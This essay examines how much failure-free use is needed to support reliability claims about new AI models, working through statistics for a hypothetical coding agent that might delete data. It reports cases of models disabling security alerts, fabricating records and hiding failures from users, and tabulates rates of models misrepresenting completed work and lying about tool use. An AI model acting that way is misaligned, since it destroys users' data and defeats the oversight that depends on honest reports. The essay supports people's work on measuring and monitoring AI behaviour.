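# How much track record is needed to predict the behaviour of newly released AI systems

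## What is being predicted, and what counts as a track record

An AI system's track record is the collection of its recorded uses under known conditions, including the failures people found. Engineers and insurers rely on such records for most machines. This is harder with AI models, because developers usually replace a model within months. Anyone who wants to give work to the newest model has to predict its behaviour from a few weeks of use, or none. Whether that is enough depends a good deal on what they are trying to predict and what they count as the model's own record.

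### From training to replacement

A language model is a program that continues text, and it can also operate a computer because computer commands are text too. Developers train it by adjusting a very large set of numbers inside it, called weights, until its outputs improve, rather than by writing its rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the process into stages. Developers first collect and filter data. In pre-training, they run the model over billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, which produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine the model by showing it examples of good work or rewarding outputs that people or automatic checks approve, and they alternate this with tests until they are satisfied with the results. They then build the model into a system by adding filters,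 web access or other software. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface and tools. A system is called an agent when the added software lets a model plan and act towards a goal with little supervision.

The next stage is deployment, when the public or the company that made the model uses it for real work. Developers keep changing the system after that. They gather feedback, train the model a little further and connect it to new sources of information.

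Each of these steps can alter behaviour, so a release starts a new record. A million tasks without a wrongly deleted file are evidence about one set of weights, used with particular tools and filters. That record may still be informative about a successor, which may behave the same way, but nothing in training guarantees that it will. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, acknowledges this in a post on how it measures alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend). It says the evidence that established confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next.

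Product names don't reliably show which system a track record covers. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, 2026, and a week later, as Levytam (2026) reported in *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab*, it was rolling out a version with separate tuning for ordinary chat, so one name can cover two sets of behaviour. Different names can also refer to the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presents two products that share a model but have different levels of safeguards, one on general sale and the other only for users in trusted access programmes. A clean record for Fable therefore doesn't automatically carry over to Mythos. Anyone keeping a track record has to note the exact version and the tools and safeguards around it.

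### How short the records are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one index of capability, worked out how long each leading model held the lead. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. The seventeen models that took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026 held it for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days. Epoch counts a change of leader even when the rise in the index is within the margin of error, so a stricter count would lengthen several of these periods. People can also go on using a model long after it loses the lead.

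The time between releases in one product line is more relevant to users. According to Epoch's table, Anthropic's Claude Opus went from version 4 in May 2025 to version 4.8 in May 2026, with gaps of 75, 111, 73, 70 and 42 days between versions. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 in 259 days, with gaps of 98, 28, 84 and 49 days (excluding GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model).

The autumn of 2026 looks much the same. OpenAI had begun deploying GPT-6 Astra by September 3, the date of the OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out about 75 days later, on November 17 (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 in September and, according to the dates in its *Announcements*, Fable 5.2 on November 9.

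A cautious user could keep using the older version while its track record grows, but there are strong reasons to switch. Rojas reports OpenAI's own figures, in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Some users also get the new version without choosing it. Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 5 the default model for its Free and Pro plans on the day it came out (*Introducing Claude Sonnet 5*, 2026).

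### Exposure is not calendar time

The size of a track record depends on exposure, the amount of use it covers in tasks, messages or (for cars) miles, rather than on weeks. Seven weeks would be very little for a new employee, but it is not necessarily little for an AI system.

A new model can accumulate a large record of conversations within days of its release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in their daily lives. If one in a hundred of them had a single conversation with a new model in its first week, that would make nearly 10 million conversations. A person who has twenty conversations a day for eighty years has about 584,000. On these made-up but plausible assumptions, the model would have about seventeen human lifetimes of conversation in its first week.

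A count of all uses can overstate a model's track record, because only uses in which the failure could have happened are relevant. Ten million chats about recipes and homework include no cases in which an agent had permission to erase a company's files. Relevant uses may also accumulate slowly if access to the model is restricted, however long it has been on the market. Some accumulate before public release, because developers first use the model for their own work. OpenAI monitors this internal use for misbehaviour, but cautions that it reflects its researchers' working habits and may not generalise to other settings.

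### A coding agent that might delete data

In a simple example, a software company runs a coding agent that does 20,000 tasks a day. Each task is one request from an engineer, carried through to the end, such as fixing a bug or moving tables to a new server. The agent has permission to delete things, because much ordinary work requires it. The company worries that the agent will sometimes delete data that nobody told it to delete.

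The agent is invented, but OpenAI has tested real models for this kind of failure. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports that destructive actions, including data loss, were significantly less likely than with GPT-5.6 Sol in tests that used realistic browsing and office environments. The frequency of such failures can therefore change markedly from one model to another.

The agent can delete a database, but it may not do so unasked. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, informally define capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do. They argue that comparing a task's difficulty with a system's abilities is not enough to predict behaviour, especially for agents. They describe an experiment from *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained one program to predict a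 model's success from the abilities each question demanded, and a second program that also had estimates of the model's propensities. The extra information improved predictions on question sets where half the questions had no answer in the accompanying text. Success on those sets depends partly on whether a model tends to answer anyway, which is separate from how much it knows.

*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests agents by putting them under pressure and offering them dangerous tools, found that a model's capability was largely unrelated to its propensities. A model's propensities can also change with its instructions. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues shifted models along their propensity scales by changing only the instructions in the prompt. An agent that normally leaves data alone may therefore behave differently when an engineer tells it that the disk must be empty by noon.

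For the company's purposes, a deletion counts as a failure whether it comes from incompetence (the agent mistypes a path) or propensity (it decides that the old tables are in the way). The distinction matters for predicting whether a better model will make fewer deletions, since more skill should reduce typing errors but may not reduce deletions the agent chooses to make.

### From "will it behave?" to a rate claim

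A rate claim is a statement that a named failure occurs less often than a specified rate, under specified conditions, over a specified period, and with a specified confidence. It can replace the question "Will the agent behave?", which has no answer that evidence could confirm or refute.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which tries to formalise such forecasts, sets out most of what a forecast must specify. It writes the forecast as *p*(*V*<sub>*t*+*h*</sub> | *H*<sub>≤*t*</sub>), the probability of an outcome *V*, such as a safe result, at a horizon *h* from now, given the history *H*. The history covers the tasks, systems and users, as well as the outputs and how they turned out. If a forecast leaves one of these unspecified, two people can agree on it while meaning different things.

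A complete claim about the coding agent might read: "We are 95 per cent confident that, over the next 75 days, the agent will delete data without authorisation in fewer than 1 in 100,000 of the tasks that this company's engineers submit, using its present model version, tools and permissions."

The failure needs a definition that two reviewers would apply in the same way. OpenAI describes an agent that disabled security alerts because it took an instruction not to send Slack messages to cover monitoring notifications. Reviewers could disagree about whether the agent disobeyed or followed a badly worded order, and they could disagree in the same way about files deleted after an engineer asks an agent to "clean up" a folder. Someone also has to notice the failure. OpenAI's auditing, in which other AI agents search for misbehaviour, found models that fabricated replacement records without telling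 the user. A deletion covered up like this could be logged as a success, so a recorded failure rate is at best the rate of detected failures.

A failure rate needs a stated denominator, such as commands or tasks. One task may involve a single command or several hundred, so an agent's failure rate per command can look reassuringly small compared with its rate per task.

Most of the difficulty comes from the conditions of use. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six hypothetical self-driving systems that all succeed 62.5 per cent of the time on average. One system's success varies with how winding the road is, another's varies with fog, and two show no simple pattern. A record that the fog-sensitive system built up on clear days would be a poor guide to its performance in fog. This is called distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which people observed a system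 and those in which they will use it. If the coding agent built its record on small test projects, and the company then uses it on the servers that hold customer accounts, the record covers a different kind of work. The shift can also happen without any decision, because users adapt their requests to what succeeded before, and engineers who trust the agent will probably give it bigger jobs.

A claim about a model's behaviour only has to hold until its maker replaces the model. If that will happen in about 75 days, a claim about the next five years would be pointless, and the new version will need its own claim.

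Confidence describes the method of checking. If an agent's true rate were at or above the limit, a method with 95 per cent confidence would accept the claim that the rate is below the limit at most 5 per cent of the time. This does not mean that an agent that passes has a 95 per cent probability of being safe. Calculating that probability also requires a prior, which is a judgement, made before seeing the evidence, of how likely the agent was to be safe.

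### Two claims about the agent

The company might want a claim of fewer than 1 unauthorised deletion in 100,000 tasks, or of fewer than 1 in 10 million. The looser limit may be enough if every file has a backup from the night before, but the stricter one starts to look reasonable if a single deletion could permanently destroy customer records.

At 20,000 tasks a day, an agent exactly at the 1-in-100,000 limit would delete something it shouldn't about once every five days. Over 75 days in service, or 1.5 million tasks, it would make about 15 such deletions, which people would presumably notice. An agent exactly at the 1-in-10-million limit would average one in 500 days. Most such agents would finish their 75 days without one, and their records would look just like those of agents that never make this mistake. The amount of failure-free use needed to support each claim can be calculated, but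 the claim that an agent meets the lower limit is already clearly harder to check.

There are broadly three positions on whether a short track record is enough. The first is that heavy use makes a short record sufficient, because a popular model meets so many cases in a few weeks that its calendar age hardly matters. The second is that no history of ordinary use is enough for the gravest failures, because these may need circumstances that ordinary use doesn't supply. OpenAI acknowledges that some consequential failures may be too rare to appear in routine traffic. The third is that other evidence can replace experience, such as tests, replays of past conversations or the model's internal computations. These positions are partly compatible, since someone might think that heavy use settles the 1-in-100,000 claim but does almost nothing to settle the 1-in-10-million claim.

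## How many uses without failure a claim requires

We can calculate how many tasks a coding agent must complete without an unauthorised deletion to support a claim about how often it makes one. The simplest calculation assumes that every task has the same chance of an unauthorised deletion and that the outcome of one task doesn't affect the next. Neither assumption is quite true of a coding agent, but the result is a baseline that we can correct later.

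### The rule of three

If the agent wrongly deletes data in a share *p* of its tasks, it has a 1 − *p* chance of getting through one task cleanly, and a (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> chance of getting through *n* of them. For 95 per cent confidence, the company needs a run so long that an agent exactly at the limit would complete it cleanly only 5 per cent of the time. It therefore sets (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 and solves for *n*, which gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The top of this fraction is −2.996 and, for small *p*, the bottom is very nearly −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*. Conversely, *n* clean uses support the claim that the rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians know this as the rule of three. (For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.)

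The claim of fewer than 1 deletion in 100,000 tasks therefore requires 300,000 clean tasks, which take the agent 15 days. The claim is then useful for the remaining 60 of its 75 days in service. The claim of fewer than 1 in 10 million requires 30 million clean tasks, which would take 1,500 days, or twenty times the agent's time in service. If the agent stays clean for all 75 days, its 1.5 million tasks support a limit of 1 in 500,000, but by then its maker is about to replace it.

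Companies can shorten the wait by pooling their records. A hundred companies with the same workload could accumulate 30 million tasks in 15 days if they ran the same version with similar permissions on similar work and shared their logs. This is probably the strongest argument that heavy use can make up for a short history.

### Failures, seen and unseen

One deletion doesn't rule out the claim, but it lengthens the record required. The company now needs a run long enough that an agent whose failure rate is at the limit would have at most one failure only 5 per cent of the time. If *m* = *np* is the expected number of failures, the chance of none is about *e*<sup>−*m*</sup> and the chance of exactly one is about *m e*<sup>−*m*</sup>. These add up to 0.05 when *m* is 4.74, so the requirement rises from 3/*p* to 4.74/*p* after one failure, and to 6.30/*p* after two. For the limit of 1 in 100,000,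 that means 474,000 tasks (24 days) after one deletion and 630,000 (about 32 days) after two.

The company has to decide in advance how many failures it will tolerate. Suppose it plans to accept the agent after 300,000 tasks without a deletion, but if there has been one, to extend the test to 474,000 tasks and accept the agent if there are no more. An agent whose deletion rate is exactly at the limit then has two chances to pass, and will pass about 7.6 per cent of the time rather than 5 per cent.

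The multipliers also assume that nobody changes the agent after it fails, which is often unrealistic. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) points out that redesigning a self-driving car after a fatal failure in testing could make the earlier fatality data obsolete. The company would likewise have to restart its count if it retrained the agent after a deletion.

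Monitoring also misses some failures. If it catches only a share *d* of deletions, the detected rate is *pd* and the number of tasks required rises to 3/(*pd*). If monitoring catches half of deletions, the company needs 600,000 tasks without a detected deletion, which takes 30 days. If monitoring catches one in five, the company needs 1.5 million tasks, which takes the agent's entire time in service.

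The company could estimate *d* by planting harmless unauthorised deletions and counting how many its reviewers find. This only works if the planted deletions resemble the real ones. If an agent covers up certain deletions, as in OpenAI's cases of fabricated replacement records, *d* may be close to zero for those deletions, and reviewing more tasks will do little to make up for it.

### The chance of another clean run

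The company may care less about the failure rate than about whether the agent will get through its remaining time without deleting anything. Estimating the chance of that requires a prior. The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* clean uses, each rate *p* has a weight proportional to (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Averaging the chance of *m* more clean uses over these weights gives (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

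After 15 clean days, the agent has done 300,000 tasks and has 1.2 million still to do. The formula gives it a 20 per cent chance of finishing them cleanly. So an agent's record can support the 1-in-100,000 claim even though the agent is more likely than not to delete something before its maker replaces it. When *m* equals *n*, the formula gives almost exactly one half, so a clean record supports only even odds of another clean run of the same length. For a 95 per cent chance, the record must be 19 times as long as the run to come, which means nearly four years of clean use to cover 75 days of work.

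These odds depend on the prior, and the uniform prior is rather strange because it gives a 50 per cent probability that an agent destroys data in more than half its tasks. A common alternative is the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) notes that regulatory guidance suggests it. With this prior, the chance of another clean run of the same length is about 71 per cent, and the chance of finishing the remaining 60 days without failure is about 45 per cent. These odds are better, but still far from the near-certainty that people might infer from a clean record.

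Software engineers have known about this limit for decades. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that some systems must be more reliable than any feasible amount of failure-free testing could establish alone. Ricky Butler and George Finelli made a similar argument the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Suppose a flight-control computer may fail no more than once in a billion hours. The rule of three then requires 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years on one machine and 342 years on a thousand.

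AI agents are easier to test in one respect, because a company can run thousands of copies at once on tasks that take minutes. It can therefore support much stricter limits on the failure rate than it could with a handful of machines running in real time. Some limits will still require more use than is available, as the 1-in-10-million claim does for a single company.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, contains the best-known modern version of the calculation. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 per cent confidence that they are at least as safe. This is the rule of three, with *p* at 1.09 in 100 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and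 a half years to cover that distance, and their software could not change significantly during that time.

### Giving credit for earlier evidence

The rule of three does not use anything the company knew before the agent started work. A Bayesian calculation can use that knowledge, but it normally needs a complete prior, with a probability for every possible range of failure rates. When the record contains few or no failures, details of the prior that nobody can justify may determine the answer. Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to avoid this problem by requiring a much less detailed prior.

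In the version that Zhao and colleagues apply to cars, an assessor supplies three numbers in addition to the limit *p*. The first is *ε*, an engineering target stricter than the limit. The second is *θ*, the assessor's probability, before any road testing, that the car meets the target. The third is *p<sub>l</sub>*, the lowest failure rate a real car could have, which is above zero because a tyre can burst even if the software is perfect.

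Infinitely many priors fit these statements, so the method uses the one that leaves the assessor least confident, after seeing the record, that the car meets the limit. For a clean record, that prior gives probability *θ* to a car exactly at the target and the rest to a car that only just misses the limit. These two possibilities are the hardest to tell apart with such a record. The odds in favour of the car at the target start at *θ* to 1 − *θ*, and *n* clean miles multiply them by about *e*<sup>*n*(*p* − *ε*)</sup>. The assessor stops when the odds reach 19 to 1, which is 95 per cent confidence.

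Zhao and colleagues use a target one hundred times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90 per cent sure that the car meets it starts with odds of 9 to 1. To reach 95 per cent, the road test has to multiply those odds by about 2.1, which takes 69 million miles instead of RAND's 275 million. An assessor who is 10 per cent sure starts at 1 to 9, so the test has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles. Both mileages agree with the formula. But the comparison with RAND mixes two meanings of confidence, because RAND's 95 per cent measures how reliable the test is, while the Bayesian figure is the probability that this particular car meets the target.

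The same calculation applies to the coding agent. Suppose the limit is 1 in 100,000 and the target is 1 in 10 million. A company that is 90 per cent sure the agent meets the target needs about 75,000 tasks without failure, or four days of use. If it is only 10 per cent sure, it needs 519,000, or 26 days.

The stricter claim is still hard to support. With a limit of 1 in 10 million, a target of 1 in a billion and the same 90 per cent initial belief, the company needs about 7.5 million clean tasks, or 377 days, to reach 95 per cent. To get there within the agent's 75 days, it would have to be about 94 per cent sure before the agent did any work. The clean record would then add less than one percentage point, so the claim would rest almost entirely on the earlier evidence.

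The source of the prior belief therefore matters a great deal. Zhao and colleagues suggest drawing on simulations, formal checks and the history of similar systems, especially how many of those that passed similar checks proved sound after long use. They are most hopeful about separate safety mechanisms that don't rely on machine learning, such as a simple system that brings the car to a stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. For the coding agent, this might be a small program that intercepts every delete command and checks it against a list of permitted folders. Such a program is much easier to verify than a language model. Even so, Zhao and colleagues concluded in 2019 that it was still an unsolved problem to justify prior beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from self-driving cars.

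The method cannot support a limit stricter than the target, however much clean use there is, because the assessor claimed no knowledge about rates below the target. With a 90 per cent prior belief, it also requires more clean use than the rule of three does for limits less than about a third above the target. A prior that is the worst case for one question may be too optimistic for another, such as the average failure rate to expect, so the assessor has to work out the worst case separately for each question.

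### Why one failure can cost so much

This saving in miles disappears once the car has a fatal crash. The worst case then puts the 90 per cent belief on a car at the floor, which Zhao and colleagues set at one fatal event in 10<sup>15</sup> miles, instead of on a car exactly at the target. This is still consistent with the assessor's stated belief, because a car at the floor meets the target. But such a car would almost never have a fatal crash, so the crash is very strong evidence that the car is the bad one. It divides the odds that the car meets the target by *p*/*p<sub>l</sub>*, which is nearly 11 million when the limit is the human rate. By the same formula, the car that needed 69 million clean miles now needs a total of about 1.56 billion.

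The published figures have the same pattern. For a limit of 4.12 in a billion, Zhao and colleagues give 3.88 billion miles after one fatality, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. For a limit of 8.72 in a billion and 43 fatalities, they give 78.9 billion miles, compared with 6.4 billion. Their table also gives a "classical" figure of 243 million miles for the one-fatality case, but it isn't directly comparable, because under the rule of three even a record with no fatalities would need 727 million miles to support the limit of 4.12 in a billion.

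The table below applies the calculation to the coding agent, with a limit of 1 in 100,000, a target of 1 in 10 million and an assumed floor of 1 in 10 billion. It gives the total number of tasks needed for 95 per cent confidence.

| Deletions so far | Rule of three and its extensions | Conservative method, 90% prior belief | Conservative method, 10% prior belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300,000 (15 days) | 75,000 (4 days) | 519,000 (26 days) |
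| One | 474,000 (24 days) | 1.23 million (61 days) | 1.67 million (83 days) |
| Two | 630,000 (32 days) | 2.38 million (119 days) | 2.82 million (141 days) |

A company with a strong belief in its agent needs more evidence after one deletion than a company that uses no prior, which seems odd. Few people who are 90 per cent sure that an agent meets its target would think it is a thousand times better than the target. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, respond to this kind of objection by claiming only that an assessor could have held the worst-case beliefs without contradicting the evidence, not that an assessor should hold them.

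I think the method can fairly be read as a stress test whose results after a failure depend heavily on the assumed floor. If the floor were 1 in 100 million, the company would need about 766,000 tasks after one deletion instead of 1.23 million. Anyone who quotes such a figure should say which floor they assumed and why.

### Tasks that depend on one another

The calculation so far treats each task as an independent trial, but a coding agent's tasks often come in batches. Fifty requests might involve the same server and the same misleadingly named folder. In the extreme case, the agent would fail on either every task in a batch or none, so 300,000 tasks in batches of fifty would amount to only 6,000 independent trials. The rule of three would then support an upper limit on the failure rate of 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 100,000.

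*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives several other reasons why failures may cluster. For example, difficult inputs can arrive together, or one failure can corrupt the software's internal state and cause more. The paper's model has two parameters: the overall failure rate *p*, and the chance *λ* that one failure immediately follows another. After a success, the chance that the next use fails is (1 − *λ*)*p*/(1 − *p*). The clean run needed for 95 per cent confidence therefore grows from 3/*p* to about 3/(*p*(1 − *λ*)). If the agent's wrongful deletions come in bursts of ten on average, *λ* is 0.9 and the company needs 3 million clean tasks. At the same overall failure rate, these bursts start only a tenth as often as isolated failures would occur, so a test of a given length is more likely to miss them.

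Nobody can measure *λ* from a record without failures. Salako and Zhao therefore have the assessor state a probability that the uses are positively correlated, and then look for the worst case as before. In the worst case, the system's overall failure rate is slightly above the acceptable limit, but once the system starts succeeding, it continues to succeed for the whole test. A longer run without failures is no evidence against this. In practice, this could happen if the tests are all too easy or the checks miss the failures.

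A small doubt about whether the tests are independent can greatly weaken the conclusion. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, the target failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and the software passes 100,000 tests. If the tests are independent, the assessor can be 99 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 4.7 in 100,000. With a prior doubt of 0.35 per cent about independence, that limit rises to 1 in 10. This is about 2,100 times higher, though Salako and Zhao describe the gap as four orders of magnitude.

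The effect is much smaller at lower levels of confidence. For the coding agent, with a 90 per cent belief in the target and a 1 per cent doubt about independence, their formula gives 95 per cent confidence in the 1-in-100,000 limit after about 89,000 clean tasks, up from 75,000. But confidence peaks at 98.8 per cent after about 680,000 tasks, so it never reaches 99 per cent. With a 5 per cent doubt, it never reaches 95 per cent. More clean tasks would not help, but the company could reduce the doubt by checking that its monitoring works and that the tasks are hard enough.

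Beyond the peak, further success lowers confidence, to about 82 per cent after 30 million clean tasks. An agent exactly at the target of 1 failure in 10 million tasks should have failed about three times by then, so its unbroken success starts to look suspicious. Salako and Muhammad find the same rise and fall with a more detailed model. This decline probably matters little for an AI model with 75 days in service, and it comes partly from the worst-case assumption that a good agent is no better than its target. Confidence levels off instead of falling if there is a real chance that the system has no faults, as Salako and Zhao allow for simple nuclear protection software.

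A few isolated failures can even help build confidence in the long run. They show that the system can fail under these tests and that somebody would notice, which rules out the most pessimistic explanation of the successes. But rebuilding confidence after them may take a very large number of uses without failure.

### Records made under other conditions

Even independent tasks are useful only if they resemble the work the agent will do. Salako and Zhao's exact requirement is that a given case be as likely to come up in testing as in real operation.

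Suppose the agent makes unauthorised deletions only when it moves a database to a new server. Such moves make up 1 in 100 of its tasks in real use, but only 1 in 1,000 during a trial on small projects. An agent at the limit of 1 unauthorised deletion in 100,000 tasks in real use would make one in every 1,000 moves. A trial of 300,000 tasks contains 300 moves, so this agent has a 74 per cent chance of passing, rather than the 5 per cent given by the rule of three. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent would require about 3,000 moves, which would take 150 days with the trial's mix of tasks or 15 days in real use.

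This correction is easy if the company knows which tasks are dangerous and has recorded them. Public records of self-driving car tests leave out much of the information needed. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report for the British defence laboratory Dstl, examined California's records of "disengagements", when a human driver takes over from the car or the car hands back control. The records give the miles driven and a brief reason for each disengagement, but not the types of road. A car tested mostly on motorways would probably have fewer disengagements than one tested on crowded city streets. The technology also changes from year to year, drivers may intervene less as they come to trust the car, and some manufacturers leave out interventions they consider unnecessary. Any of these could produce an apparent improvement. Bloomfield and colleagues think that full access to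 a planned testing programme could solve some of these problems, but that road tests alone are unlikely to provide enough evidence for every environment.

Salako and Muhammad describe a more careful record for a safety monitor, a part of the car's software that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. They count only uses within an "operational slice", such as daytime driving on dry city streets, at junctions with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with version 5.2 of the software. A case that differs only in speed band belongs to another slice. They warn that their results apply only until the next significant software update or change in the operating environment.

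Counting only one kind of task makes a record more relevant but also much smaller. If the company wanted to claim fewer than 1 deletion in 100,000 database moves, rather than in 100,000 tasks of all kinds, it would need 300,000 database moves without a deletion. At 200 a day, that would take over four years.

Safeguards also complicate the count. If the monitor makes the car brake and no accident follows, the car might have been safe without braking. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, and Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that the result depends on the model used. The company would have the same difficulty whenever its permission system blocked a delete command.

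Their main result concerns logs that record how many failures occurred but not which type. A safety monitor can fail by intervening when it shouldn't or by not intervening when it should. While the record is clean, the number of uses required is the same whether or not the log distinguishes the two. After one failure, the number can differ greatly. In one of their examples, the monitor fails once after about 900 billion clean decisions. An assessor who takes the type of failure into account then needs about 10 trillion more to regain 95 per cent confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as one who doesn't.

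If the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor would never fail in one of the two ways, a single failure of that type reduces worst-case confidence to zero, and no number of clean decisions can restore it. These are extreme results from illustrative numbers, and they assume that every failure is labelled correctly. But they show that a vague log can make recovery from a failure look far easier than the evidence justifies.

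For the coding agent, the two types might be a mistyped path and a deliberate decision to remove old tables. If the log records only "deletion", Salako and Muhammad would advise repeating the calculation for each type it could have been and using the lowest resulting confidence.

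## How far an earlier model's record carries over to its successor

Suppose the old version of the coding agent did one million tasks without an unauthorised deletion. When the maker releases a new version, the company can count all of those tasks towards the new version's record, count each as a fraction of a task, or ignore them.

The choice matters a great deal for the claim of fewer than 1 deletion in 100,000 tasks, which requires 300,000 clean tasks. The new version needs no trial if the old tasks count in full, but if they count for nothing it needs 15 days, a fifth of its time in service, and the version after it will need the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticises the same all-or-nothing habit among people who assess self-driving cars, because full reuse can lead to overconfidence and starting again wastes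 evidence that was expensive to collect.

### Discounting with a weight

A company can discount the old record by giving it a weight *a* between 0 and 1. Statisticians call this method the power prior, because the weight enters the calculation as an exponent. The chance of *n*<sub>0</sub> clean tasks, (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*<sub>0</sub></sup>, becomes (1 − *p*)<sup>*an*<sub>0</sub></sup>, which is the chance of *an*<sub>0</sub> clean tasks. At a weight of 0.1, one million old tasks count as 100,000. The new version then needs 200,000 tasks of its own instead of 300,000, so its trial takes 10 days instead of 15.

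| Weight | Old tasks count as | Trial of the new version | Chance that a version exactly at the limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 300,000 tasks (15 days) | 5% |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 200,000 tasks (10 days) | 14% |
| 0.2 | 200,000 | 100,000 tasks (5 days) | 37% |
| 0.3 | 300,000 | none | 100% |

The last column shows the effect of a wrong weight. It assumes that the new version fails at exactly 1 in 100,000, however well the old one behaved. The company would report 95 per cent confidence in every row, but at a weight of 0.2 it would accept this bad version more than a third of the time.

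A weight of 1/*f* on the old version's record is safe if the new version fails at most *f* times as often as the old one. Suppose the company knows that the failure rate has risen by no more than a factor of ten. If the new version fails at the limit of 1 in 100,000 tasks, the old one must have failed at a rate of at least 1 in a million, so its chance of completing a million tasks without a failure was at most 37 per cent. The new version has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100,000 tasks without a failure. A million clean tasks by the old version are therefore worth 100,000 by the new one, which justifies a weight of 0.1.

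So the company needs an argument about how much could have changed. It might compare the two versions' training methods, tools and permissions, run both on the same tasks, or look at how far earlier releases departed from their predecessors. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) recommends this general approach of modelling the change instead of treating old data as if they described the new system. It warns that uncertainty about the effect of a change often outweighs the information in the old data. Enough experience with the new system would correct a bad starting assumption, but that much experience usually isn't available.

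One method it describes is to identify the ways the old and new systems can fail and ask experts how each design change will affect those failures. The company could do this separately for mistyped paths and deliberate deletions, and give the two kinds of failure different weights.

Old records add much less support to the claim of fewer than 1 deletion in 10 million tasks, because each new release discounts them again. Suppose every version does 1.5 million clean tasks and every release halves the weight of all earlier records. Even an endless line of predecessors then contributes only 1.5 million tasks in total (750,000 plus 375,000 and so on). The total, including the new version's own 1.5 million, would reach the 30 million needed to support the claim only if each release preserved 95 per cent of the earlier records' weight.

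### How well the previous rate predicts the next one

The best direct test of how much behaviour changes between models is in OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, July 2026). The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four successive models. For GPT-5.4, it compared two forecasts of how often each kind would occur. The first, the previous-rate baseline, assumes that each kind will occur exactly as often as it did with GPT-5.2, the model before it in the study. The second comes from deployment simulation, in which the unreleased model writes the next reply in real past conversations.

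Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the number of failures they later found in GPT-5.4's real traffic. Simulation scored better than the baseline, which used GPT-5.2's failure rates, in 11 of the 20 categories. Its average score was no better, however, and a significance test gave *p* = 0.66, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. An earlier version of the analysis was more favourable to simulation, with *p* = 0.20, but the researchers then discovered that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7, which made the baseline look worse than it was.

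The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies. "Confirmation hacking" means asking for needless confirmation instead of doing the task, and "calculator hacking" means using the browser as a calculator while behaving as though the model had run a search.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 (baseline forecast) | Simulation forecast | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
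| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The average score depends mostly on common failures. Simulation's large advantage on lying about tools almost exactly cancelled its large disadvantage on fabricated facts, while its advantage on extremism barely affected the average. The overall tie is therefore weak evidence about rare failures, such as an unauthorised deletion.

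The baseline did badly where behaviour changed. Simulation came closer than the baseline in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the other 9. This comparison is a little unfair to the baseline, because a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong where rates changed, and nobody could have picked out those 11 categories in advance. Still, they made up more than half of the 20 categories, and in six of them the rate changed by a factor of at least 2.5.

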